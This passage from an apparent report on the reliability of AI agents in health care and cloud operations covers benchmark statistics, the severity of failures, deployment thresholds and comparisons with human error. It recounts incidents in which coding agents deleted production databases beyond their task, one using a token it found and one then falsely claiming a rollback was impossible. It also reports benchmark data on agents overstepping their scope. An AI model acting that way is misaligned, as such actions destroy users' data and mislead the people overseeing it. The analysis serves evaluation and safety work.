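Running an agent thousands of times can be cheap. The GPT-4.1 agent cost 1.4 to 6.7 cents a run on MedAgentBench, so 30,000 runs would cost roughly $400 to $2,000. Cloud repairs are slower, and Incident-Arena allows an hour for each attempt. At that length, 30,000 attempts would take more than three years of machine time, though many could run in parallel.

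It is much harder to find 30,000 different realistic tasks and a grader good enough to score them. A grader that wrongly failed one correct order in 1,000 would report about 30 failures from a perfect agent. One that passed bad orders could hide the failures the test was meant to find.

With few trials, even an ordinary success rate is very uncertain. Flash repaired 6 of 11 systems on AIOpsLab, or 54.55%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 23% to 83%, so two decimal places imply far too much precision. ReAct repaired 4 of 11, with an interval of about 11% to 69%, and these results alone can't establish that Flash was better at repairs. Even a perfect 13 out of 13 on the enlarged suite would be compatible with a failure rate of about 21%.

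### Three hundred tasks from ten templates

An agent that misreads one of the 30 versions of a MedAgentBench template will probably misread others. Statisticians adjust for tasks grouped this way with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the whole group passes or fails together. Dividing the benchmark's 300 tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be about as informative.

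| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Upper bound on failure rate if all 300 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 26% |

Li and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of realistic correlations. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of its attempts at retail tasks but only 8% at car insurance, and its results across the five business domains imply a ρ of about 0.2. Claude Opus 5's results were more even and imply a ρ of about 0.05. The ρ within MedAgentBench's templates is probably higher than either, because thirty versions of one template resemble one another more than a hundred tasks from the same industry do.

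The adjustment matters for claims about work outside the ten templates. If a hospital used the agent only for those ten jobs, the 300 tasks would count as almost 300 independent tasks.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 507 tasks 20 times each, for 10,140 attempts. If these had been independent, the standard error of its score would have been about 0.47 percentage points. The correct calculation, which groups the 20 attempts at each task, gave 1.91. The 10,140 attempts therefore gave about as much precision as 610 independent ones. Similarly, running MedAgentBench 100 times would produce 30,000 trials but far less evidence than 30,000 different tasks. Repetition is still useful because it measures consistency, but it does little to widen the range of work tested.

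Even specialists can mistake related tasks for independent ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its author made this error with 370 coding tasks from 46 repositories and published an overly optimistic interval as a result.

### A small error rate at high volume

An agent with a 98% success rate still makes many errors when it does a lot of work. Suppose a large hospital sends 5,000 orders a day through such an agent. That would produce 100 wrong orders a day, or 36,500 a year. The chance of at least one error would pass 50% by the 35th order, probably within the first 15 minutes. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, there would still be one wrong order every two days on average.

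Cloud operations involve fewer actions, but each one can affect more people. Microsoft reports that its agents have mitigated 35,000 incidents. A hypothetical error rate of 2% across those incidents would mean 700 bad repairs.

Not all of these errors would do harm, and people would catch some of them. An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the agent is consistent, the 100 wrong orders might all concern one drug, and a pharmacist could notice within hours, whereas an inconsistent agent's errors would be scattered across the hospital and harder to notice.

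### When the agent changes

All these trials test one version of one agent. The fifth premise is that the agent deployed is the agent tested, which is no longer true once the agent gets a new model, prompt or tool. The old score then doesn't measure the deployed version, though it may still be a reasonable guess about how that version performs.

A newer model from the same company can do worse than an older one. In Li and colleagues' tests, which used the same harness for each model, GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.9% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. On car insurance tasks, the success rate was 63% with GPT-5.4 and 47% with GPT-6 Astra. A company that upgraded because of general benchmark scores would have had no warning of this drop.

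Changes to the harness can matter as much. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the team's own harness. Based on that improvement and the correction of some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved. Changing the harness can also change the kinds of failure that occur. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 14 of the 18 failures caused by a wrong metric or calculation came from a single harness, while timeouts were concentrated in another. Staff used to looking for one harness's mistakes could miss different mistakes after a switch.

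Retesting starts with a record of exactly what is running, including the model version, prompt, tools, limits and the contents of any memory. The old and new versions should then attempt the same set of tasks, repeating each task several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares such results task by task, using a paired statistical test on the number of successes. This can show that an update has improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, even if the average has not changed.

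*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin and keeping the metrics separate instead of combining them into one score. It also suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. The first two recommendations would suit a hospital, because a minimum set after the results are in is too easy to adjust, and a good average can hide a serious decline in one type of order.

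The number of tasks needed depends on how small a decline the hospital wants to detect. It would need about 1,100 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, using a standard test at the 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting at regular intervals even when the agent has not changed, because the databases and tools around it change.

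Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 would take another 30,000 trials without a failure after every update. If the vendor updates the product monthly, that is about 1,000 trials a day. Buyers can avoid some of this retesting by freezing the version they tested, but they then go without the vendor's fixes. They also have to freeze any memory the agent builds up, or the agent will keep changing.

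## Failures that do harm and failures that do not

The fourth premise is that an agent's remaining failures are tolerable in kind and number. A success rate gives the number of failures but not their kind, so it can't show how much harm an agent does.

Suppose a cautious agent fails 10% of its tasks, always by stopping to ask a person what to do. A bolder agent fails only 2%, but it writes a wrong order in a quarter of those failures and stops to ask in the rest. Over 1,000 tasks, the cautious agent hands back 100 and writes no wrong orders, while the bolder one hands back 15 and writes 5 wrong orders. A leaderboard would put the bolder agent eight points ahead, with a success rate of 98% against 90%.

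In a hospital that sends 5,000 orders a day through its agent, the bolder agent would write 25 wrong orders a day and ask 75 questions. The cautious agent would avoid those wrong orders but ask 500 questions. At two minutes per question, staff would spend about 17 hours a day answering the cautious agent, compared with 2.5 hours for the bolder one. Most hospitals would presumably accept the extra work to avoid the errors, though a hospital whose pharmacists reliably catch them might not. Stopping to ask can also do harm, for example if an agent asks about an urgent antibiotic at three in the morning and nobody answers.

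Benchmarks rarely separate these outcomes, so the GPT-4.1 agent's missed heparin and ondansetron cancellations counted the same as wrongly formatted answers.

### What makes a failure serious

The harm from a wrong action depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it, how easily people notice it, how many patients or services it affects, and how soon the harm begins.

| Property | Health records | Cloud operations |
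|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel a wrong drug order only until a nurse gives the dose. | Engineers can undo a bad scaling change in seconds, but they need a backup to restore a deleted database. |
| Detectability | A false diagnosis looks like any other entry in the chart. | A crashed service sets off an alert, but switching off a database's access control may not. |
| Number affected | A wrong dose harms one patient, while an error in a shared order template can reach hundreds. | Restarting one pod may affect nobody, while a bad traffic rule can cut off every customer. |
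| Time until harm | A large potassium overdose can be dangerous within hours, while a missing referral may do harm months later. | Deleting a live database stops the service at once, while deleting old logs does harm only when an engineer needs them. |

A reversible error does no harm if somebody corrects it in time, so it helps to compare how long people take to notice a failure with how long the failure takes to do harm. A deleted database is obvious, but the service is already down when the alert arrives. There may be months to correct a false diagnosis before it does harm, but nobody has a reason to look for it.

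Patients sometimes find errors that professionals have missed, though only in what they get to read. The watchdog Healthwatch England collected errors made by AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name, and patients were often the ones who noticed such errors, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

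Some failures are irreversible as soon as they happen. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A benchmark that graded only the accuracy of the summary might well have passed the agent.

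### Combining frequency with severity

Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their reliability study through a separate safety score. It uses a classic definition of risk, the probability of a violation times its expected severity:

R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks at least one rule. The second factor is the average severity across those tasks, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If the agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst counts. A language model looks for violations in the full record of each attempt, so an agent can lose points even on a task it completed.

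Suppose each of the bolder agent's wrong orders is a high-severity violation and asking a question is not a violation. The cautious agent scores 1 on safety, and the bolder agent scores 1 − 0.005 × 1 = 0.995. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the overall reliability score, 25 wrong orders a day would lower that score by about 0.001.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent could, for example, behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so better consistency cannot make up for a decline in safety.

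The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because it is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, and a hospital would need both figures. It would also need its own severity weights, because this scale counts a severe violation as four times as bad as a minor one, and few doctors would rate a lethal overdose as only four times as bad as a badly written note.

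On the airline tasks, the researchers looked for unauthorized changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following company policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. But an agent with no severe violations in 130 independent attempts might still commit them in about 2% of tasks.

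### Guessing at vague instructions

MedAgentBench's instructions are explicit, so it does not test how agents handle vague ones, a common cause of harmful actions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each job is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool.

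The researchers varied only the wording of the instruction, in three ways. They changed how clearly it stated what the user wanted done (four levels). They also changed whether it named the exact object to change or used a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several (four levels). Finally, they changed whether it placed the job on a contained development system or on a shared production system, where a mistake would spread further (two levels). This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job and 2,208 prompts in all. The system and the correct action stay the same across the 32 versions, so differences in behavior should come from the wording.

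Each agent worked in an isolated container with confirmation prompts switched off. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the job required. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action without overstepping.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question | Overstepped, among runs in which it acted |
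|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

The paper's abstract reports that the agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, they overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3%.

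DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes but also overstepped most often, so ranking agents by success rate would put the most damaging one first. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code was no more accurate than DeepSeek-v4 when it acted, but it did less damage because it often asked a question instead.

Vague targets caused most of the problems. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the exact object to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because an agent choosing among several matching objects can be right only by luck. More tellingly, agents still acted in 59.5% of runs at the vaguest level, when they could have asked for clarification.

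Agents acted almost as often when their actions could do more widespread damage, in 64.0% of runs on shared production systems compared with 65.5% on contained systems. An engineer would presumably be more cautious before changing something that every customer depends on. These agents were not, so caution did not make the most serious failures rarer.

The kind of job mattered more. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on jobs that change a single object, such as a code branch. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure settings, where a change made for one service can affect others. The 77.2% figure comes from very few jobs (seven in the paper's task list, but three in its discussion of limitations).

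These rates don't predict how often agents overstep in real work. Three quarters of the prompts were deliberately written with an ambiguous target, and the models tested are well behind today's best. The grader also accepts only one intended action per job, although an agent might choose a defensible alternative. Ji and colleagues present the results as a stress test of agents that work without human confirmation.

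Agents also overstep in ordinary coding work. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and created unrequested test and draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Even a count of oversteps does not measure harm, because a leftover script is usually just clutter, while a changed configuration file can stop a service.

### Two deleted databases

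In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a declared freeze on changes, and Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

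The Stack is skeptical of the more dramatic version. Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, the term "production" overstated the status of a quickly built project, and Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results is also weak evidence, because the model generated it after the event.

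The agent's access to the data is easier to explain, because the development and live versions of the app shared one database. SaaStr concedes it had not realized this. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate the development and live databases. With that separation, an agent restricted to the development database could have ignored every warning without deleting live records.

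The second deletion came nine months later. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, the agent deleted the company's production database with one call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its task concerned only a staging environment, a copy for testing. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted about 30 hours and that rental companies temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings.

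Railway's account of the technical cause is the most detailed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire Railway account. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

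Railway recovered the PocketOS database. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Citing Crane, Leib (2026) also reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data has been restored. Early reports described the data as gone, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss".

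People also disagree about who was at fault. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed Railway's interface, tokens and backups more than the model. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many online commenters blamed Crane. The safeguards were clearly poor, but the agent also made a serious mistake, because nobody had asked it to delete anything.

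MedAgentBench and AIOpsLab would not have revealed either fault. Neither tests whether an agent obeys a standing order to change nothing, and AIOpsLab's orchestrator controls the agent's access, so none of its tests includes a forgotten token to another system. UnderspecBench comes closer, and Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a motivation for it. A more direct test would leave a powerful token in a file, put a small obstacle in the way of the task, and record how often the agent uses the token. But even one misuse in 10,000 sessions could destroy a company's database. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion however the agent behaved.

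### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, was reportedly down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442*). The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" (CRN, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The newspaper's sources also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as human staff and that their work did not go through the usual approval (TechRadar, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*).

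Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says no customers inquired about the interruption, and it calls the newspaper's report of a second event "entirely false". Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An agent may have made a poor choice that the wrong permissions allowed. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, which would guard against both problems.

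If the newspaper's account is right, AIOpsLab's grader might even have passed the repair. Deleting and re-creating a broken environment is a reasonable way to fix a small demonstration application, where it might take minutes.

### A false diagnosis in a London record

Few clinical agents can place orders yet, so the better-documented clinical cases involve tools that write text for the record. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his twenties whose London practice used a tool called Annie to summarize incoming documents. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie's summary listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease instead, along with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

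A staff member noticed the errors but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, apparently because of the false entry. A nurse questioned the diagnosis the next day, at a blood test the practice had already scheduled.

A representative of Britain's National Health Service called this a "one-off case of human error". Another employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, because a false summary enters the record only when the tool makes an error and the reviewer fails to correct it.

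Of the four incidents, this one would have been the easiest to predict with a benchmark. A grader that compared each summary with its source document would have failed this summary, though a small test could miss such errors if they are rare. Testing the tool alone would not have measured how often tired or interrupted staff save the wrong version. The practice had the safeguard that vendors usually recommend, a person who checks every document.

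### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports record failures but not uneventful uses, so they cannot give a failure rate. The three cloud and coding incidents within ten months could be three failures in ten thousand sessions or in a hundred million. Microsoft's count of mitigated incidents cannot supply the missing number of sessions, because it covers different agents doing different work.

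The reported cases are also unrepresentative, because sudden, visible failures are more likely to be reported than hidden ones. The public learned of both deleted databases because the founders posted about them, and a database that vanishes in nine seconds is newsworthy. A wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects seldom becomes news, and a false diagnosis can't be reported if nobody notices it. This bias is probably worse in medicine than in cloud operations.

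One report can still show that a failure is possible and how it happened, which is often enough to justify a new safeguard or test. Railway changed its interface after a single deletion. But a list of incidents can't show that agents are more dangerous than the engineers and clinicians who would otherwise do the work, because people also delete databases and enter wrong diagnoses.

In health care, even systematic collection of these reports is new. The patient-safety organization ECRI expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors only in August 2026, to fill what it considers a gap in clinical data, according to Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. Hospitals would struggle to supply the missing count of uses because they may not know about every agent in use. Bettelheim cites a survey for the security company Imprivata in which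 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were in use without formal approval from their IT departments.

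## How good is good enough, and compared with what

Hospitals and cloud companies already tolerate a steady rate of errors from their staff. If they required agents never to fail, they would reject tools that make fewer mistakes than people do. The fourth premise therefore needs to include an acceptable failure rate as well as a kind of failure. That rate depends on what the work is worth, how much harm a failure does and how well the current process works.

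### The case for relying on scores

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. In the essay, which JAMA published in August 2026, they argue that AI alone is likely to outdo both doctors and doctors aided by AI at the thinking parts of medicine, such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Once that happens, they argue, a doctor who corrects the AI will tend to make the care worse.

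Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies comparing AI with physicians or ordinary care. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Patients without the tool therefore waited about six weeks longer, a delay that no list of AI incidents includes. Staff shortages make delaying such tools more harmful, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the world will be short of more than 10 million health workers by 2030.

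Anyone can also rerun a benchmark at little cost. Jonathan Chen, MedAgentBench's senior author, wants reproducible tasks so that developers can measure progress and improve on it. Few buyers can run a clinical trial, so without such tests most would have to rely on demonstrations and sales figures.

EDB (2026), a database company, provides a typical sales figure. It timed a single scenario, a slow query caused by a missing index, and reports that a skilled administrator needed 60 to 85 minutes to resolve it while the company's agent needed 8 to 9. The figure may well be right, but the seller chose the scenario, and it doesn't show how the agent would handle corrupted data. A public benchmark that tests agents on a hundred database faults the seller did not choose would be better evidence, even if the benchmark were flawed.

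The American Medical Association rejects autonomous care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". Ranji makes a more specific objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He says hospitals spent decades improving measurable steps of care and learned that better scores on those steps do not always leave patients better off. His example is a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI tool improved doctors' documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

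Some benchmark developers are cautious too. Jonathan Chen, one of them, helped lead a January 2026 report on clinical AI. Stanford Medicine (2026) introduces the report by warning that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations.

Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs the health-AI company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their insulin example is stronger, but it comes from a randomized trial with real patients, and a hospital that relied on a benchmark score would skip that kind of evidence. Their argument shows that scores are a better basis for decisions than sales demonstrations, but it gives much weaker support for deploying a system on a score alone.

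### Weighing successes against harm

A buyer should deploy an agent when the value of its successes, less the expected harm from its failures and the cost of running and checking it, exceeds the net value of the present process. For a single task, the rule is

s·v − (1 − s)·h − c > B

where s is the success rate, v the value of a correct result, h the average harm from a failure, c the cost of running and checking the agent, and B the net value per task of the present process.

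The figures in this example are invented. A clinic handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month, and each correct renewal is worth $20. Staff time costs $10 per renewal, and staff get 30 of the 1,000 wrong. The agent costs $2 per renewal, including spot checks, and gets 20 wrong. In the mild case, every failure by staff or the agent delays a harmless drug and costs $100 to fix. In the severe case, the agent makes one of its 20 errors by renewing a drug that the patient's failing kidneys can no longer clear, causing $20,000 in harm.

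| | Staff | Agent, mild failures | Agent, one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Value of correct renewals | $19,400 | $19,600 | $19,600 |
| Harm from failures | $3,000 | $2,000 | $21,900 |
| Staff time, or running and checking | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net value | $6,400 | $15,600 | −$4,300 |

The agent has a 98% success rate in both cases, but it is clearly better than the staff in the mild case and worse in the severe one. The staff become the better choice when the average harm per failure passes $560. If the staff also make one severe error in every 1,000 renewals, their net value falls to −$13,500 and the agent is better again. So the clinic needs to know how severe its own staff's errors are, as well as the agent's.

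Suppose a cloud company has 100 outages a month, each costing $100 a minute, and its engineers take an hour to fix one. The outages cost $600,000 a month. An agent fixes 90 of them in 10 minutes each. It fails on the other 10 without doing any damage, and after 10 minutes an engineer takes over and needs the usual hour. The total falls to $160,000. Now suppose one of those 10 failures deletes a database, so that outage costs $500,000 instead of $7,000. The total rises to $653,000, and the company would do better with its engineers, even though the agent still fixes 90% of outages.

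Having an engineer check each repair may be worth the cost. If approval took 15 minutes and the engineer always stopped the deletion, the outages would cost $310,000, not counting the engineers' time. Reviewers miss things, so the actual saving would be smaller.

In their follow-up to MedAgentBench, Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler comparison of success rate, time and cost. They point out that an agent with a success rate one point lower, but much cheaper and faster, may complete more work for the same money while leaving slightly more errors for people to deal with. This comparison is sensible for booking appointments, but it leaves out h, which determined the result in both examples above.

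The rule works only if the owner can survive the worst case, and a small company might not survive a $500,000 loss even if the average month is good. The owner may also benefit while someone else is harmed. A clinic saves staff time while a patient suffers the overdose, so a clinic that counted only its own money would deploy too early. People are reluctant to put a dollar value on damage to a patient's kidneys, but a clinic that refuses to do so still has to decide whether to deploy, and will be weighing that harm by a method it hasn't stated.

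### Thresholds in use

Chen and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at their requirement that clinical agents be more than 95% accurate. At 95% accuracy, the hospital that sends 5,000 orders a day through its agent would have 250 wrong orders a day.

Solving the rule above for the success rate gives the threshold a buyer actually needs:

s > (B + c + h) / (v + h)

For the clinic with mild failures, the threshold is 90.3%. Including the severe failure raises the average harm to $1,095 and the threshold to 99.0%. A 95% threshold would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the second, although the job and the clinic are the same in both.

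In Utah's prescription program, physicians review the agent's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Basing review on a patient count is easy to administer, but even 250 cases without an error would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2%.

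Cloud companies set availability targets for their services. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and a team that has used it up typically stops releasing new features until the service is stable again. A company could count downtime from an agent's bad repairs against the same budget, which has the advantage of weighting each failure by how long it lasts. The 30 hours of disruption at PocketOS would have used up about three and a half years of such a budget.

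A 99.9% availability target does not mean the agent needs a 99.9% success rate, because a failed repair may cause no downtime or a whole day of it. The target also does not count harm that leaves the service running, such as the loss of a table of old orders or a database left open to strangers. An error budget fits medicine even less well, because a month without errors does not make up for an overdose in the next one.

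Other industries have much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For SIL 4, the highest safety level for industrial protection systems, they give a limit of 1 dangerous failure in 100,000. (The standard itself sets a band, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, for systems that act only on demand.)

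These numbers can't simply carry over to agents. They cover only catastrophic or dangerous failures, while a benchmark counts every failure, including a date in the wrong format. They also use different units, and an hour of flight is not comparable to a drug order.

The larger difference is in how engineers show that a system meets the target. For an aircraft, they calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and the redundancy among them, because testing it for a billion hours would take more than 114,000 years. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of a language model are not independent, since an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the other. A model also has no parts with known failure rates.

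Aviation's practice of setting a lower tolerable rate for worse outcomes does carry over. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes a similar framework that the US Food and Drug Administration is considering, which would assess a generative AI device's risk by its autonomy and the harm its wrong outputs could do. A hospital could apply aviation's practice by allowing one misfiled note in a hundred but only one dangerous dose in many thousands.

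### How often people get it wrong

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human database administrators on 106 repair scenarios. The scenarios use live databases running on PostgreSQL, a common open-source system, with traffic and several sources of monitoring data. To pass safely, an agent or administrator must achieve a measurable recovery without breaking any safety constraint. The administrators did this in 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system in 17.9%. The 848 automated runs work out to one attempt per scenario by each of eight systems, so the scores correspond to 99 and 19 scenarios.

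Across the eight systems, agents diagnosed 32.7% of the faults correctly and repaired 19.6%, but only 12.4% of runs were safe passes. Presumably, then, more than a third of the successful repairs were unsafe, similar to the pattern in Incident-Arena. Even on the easier scenarios, only 19.6% of runs were safe passes.

A gap this large can't be due to chance, though it has probably narrowed since July. Two of the systems used GPT-5.5. The newer GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its attempts on Incident-Arena, but that is a different test and has no human score. The human score of 93.4% also depends on how many people took the test, how long they had and how well they knew the system, so it is a reference point rather than a rate for the whole profession. Even so, a company clearly should not have let an agent repair its databases unattended last summer.

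Comparisons with doctors look far more favorable to agents. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* reports on the PROTECT study of Scottish hospitals, which found errors in 7.5% of 44,726 prescribed items. Consultants, the most senior doctors, made errors in 6.3% of theirs. An agent's 98% score on MedAgentBench seems excellent next to these figures, even though the agent's designers used the grader's output to reach it.

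But the two figures measure different things. The doctors had to decide what to prescribe, while MedAgentBench gives agents the dosing rules. The definition of an error also varies widely between studies. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* lists older American estimates from 0.4% to 15.4%. Most errors are not serious. A 2012 study of British general practice, cited in *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice*, found a clinically important error in 1 of every 20 items and a serious one in 1 of every 550. The serious error rate, about 0.18%, is more useful for the decision rule, but MedAgentBench reports no equivalent for agents.

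Human error rates also depend on when errors are counted. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, searched a large health system's logs for orders that clinicians placed and then quickly canceled. Of 21.4 million orders in 2018, clinicians canceled about 386,000 (1.8%) within 30 minutes. In 11,537 cases, or about 54 per 100,000 orders, the same clinician then placed the order for a different patient, which suggests that the first order was for the wrong patient. Clinicians also cancel orders for reasons other than error. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 66% of medication orders canceled within 45 minutes were errors.

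These are near misses, which clinicians caught before they reached the patient. An agent in the original MedAgentBench can't correct a mistake this way because it has no function for canceling an order. A hospital could run the same search on its own logs to get a baseline for its staff, which would be more relevant than a national average. The search would find few of an agent's errors, though, since an agent that doesn't notice a mistake won't cancel the order.

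The present process can also improve without an agent. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomized user test in which 34 of 120 orders (28.3%) had errors with current practice, compared with 8 of 120 (6.6%) with a better ordering tool. A hospital that can buy the better tool should compare an agent with doctors who use it. Some comparisons in the JAMA essay instead give doctors fewer resources than they have in normal practice. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

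### Objections to a human yardstick

Regulators are also interested in comparing AI with humans. The FDA has suggested a competency assessment for generative AI devices, inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. But even an agent with the same error rate as a doctor would differ from a doctor in important ways.

Unlike a doctor, the same agent may work in hundreds of hospitals. Suppose 100 hospitals receive the same ambiguous new dosing instruction, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If 100 doctors read it separately, an average of one hospital will get it wrong, and there is almost no chance that all of them will. If identical copies of one agent read it and always agree, there is a 99% chance that every hospital gets it right and a 1% chance that all 100 get it wrong. The average is the same, but a region's specialists and intensive care beds can cope with overdoses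 at one hospital far more easily than at a hundred at once.

There is some evidence that companies using the same agent would see the same mistakes. Fu and colleagues found that each combination of model and harness in Incident-Arena had its own pattern of failure. The two GPT-6 models ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures, compared with under a tenth for most others. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and several more made forbidden changes in a quarter to a third of their failures. This evidence is only suggestive because Fu and colleagues did not compare separate sites.

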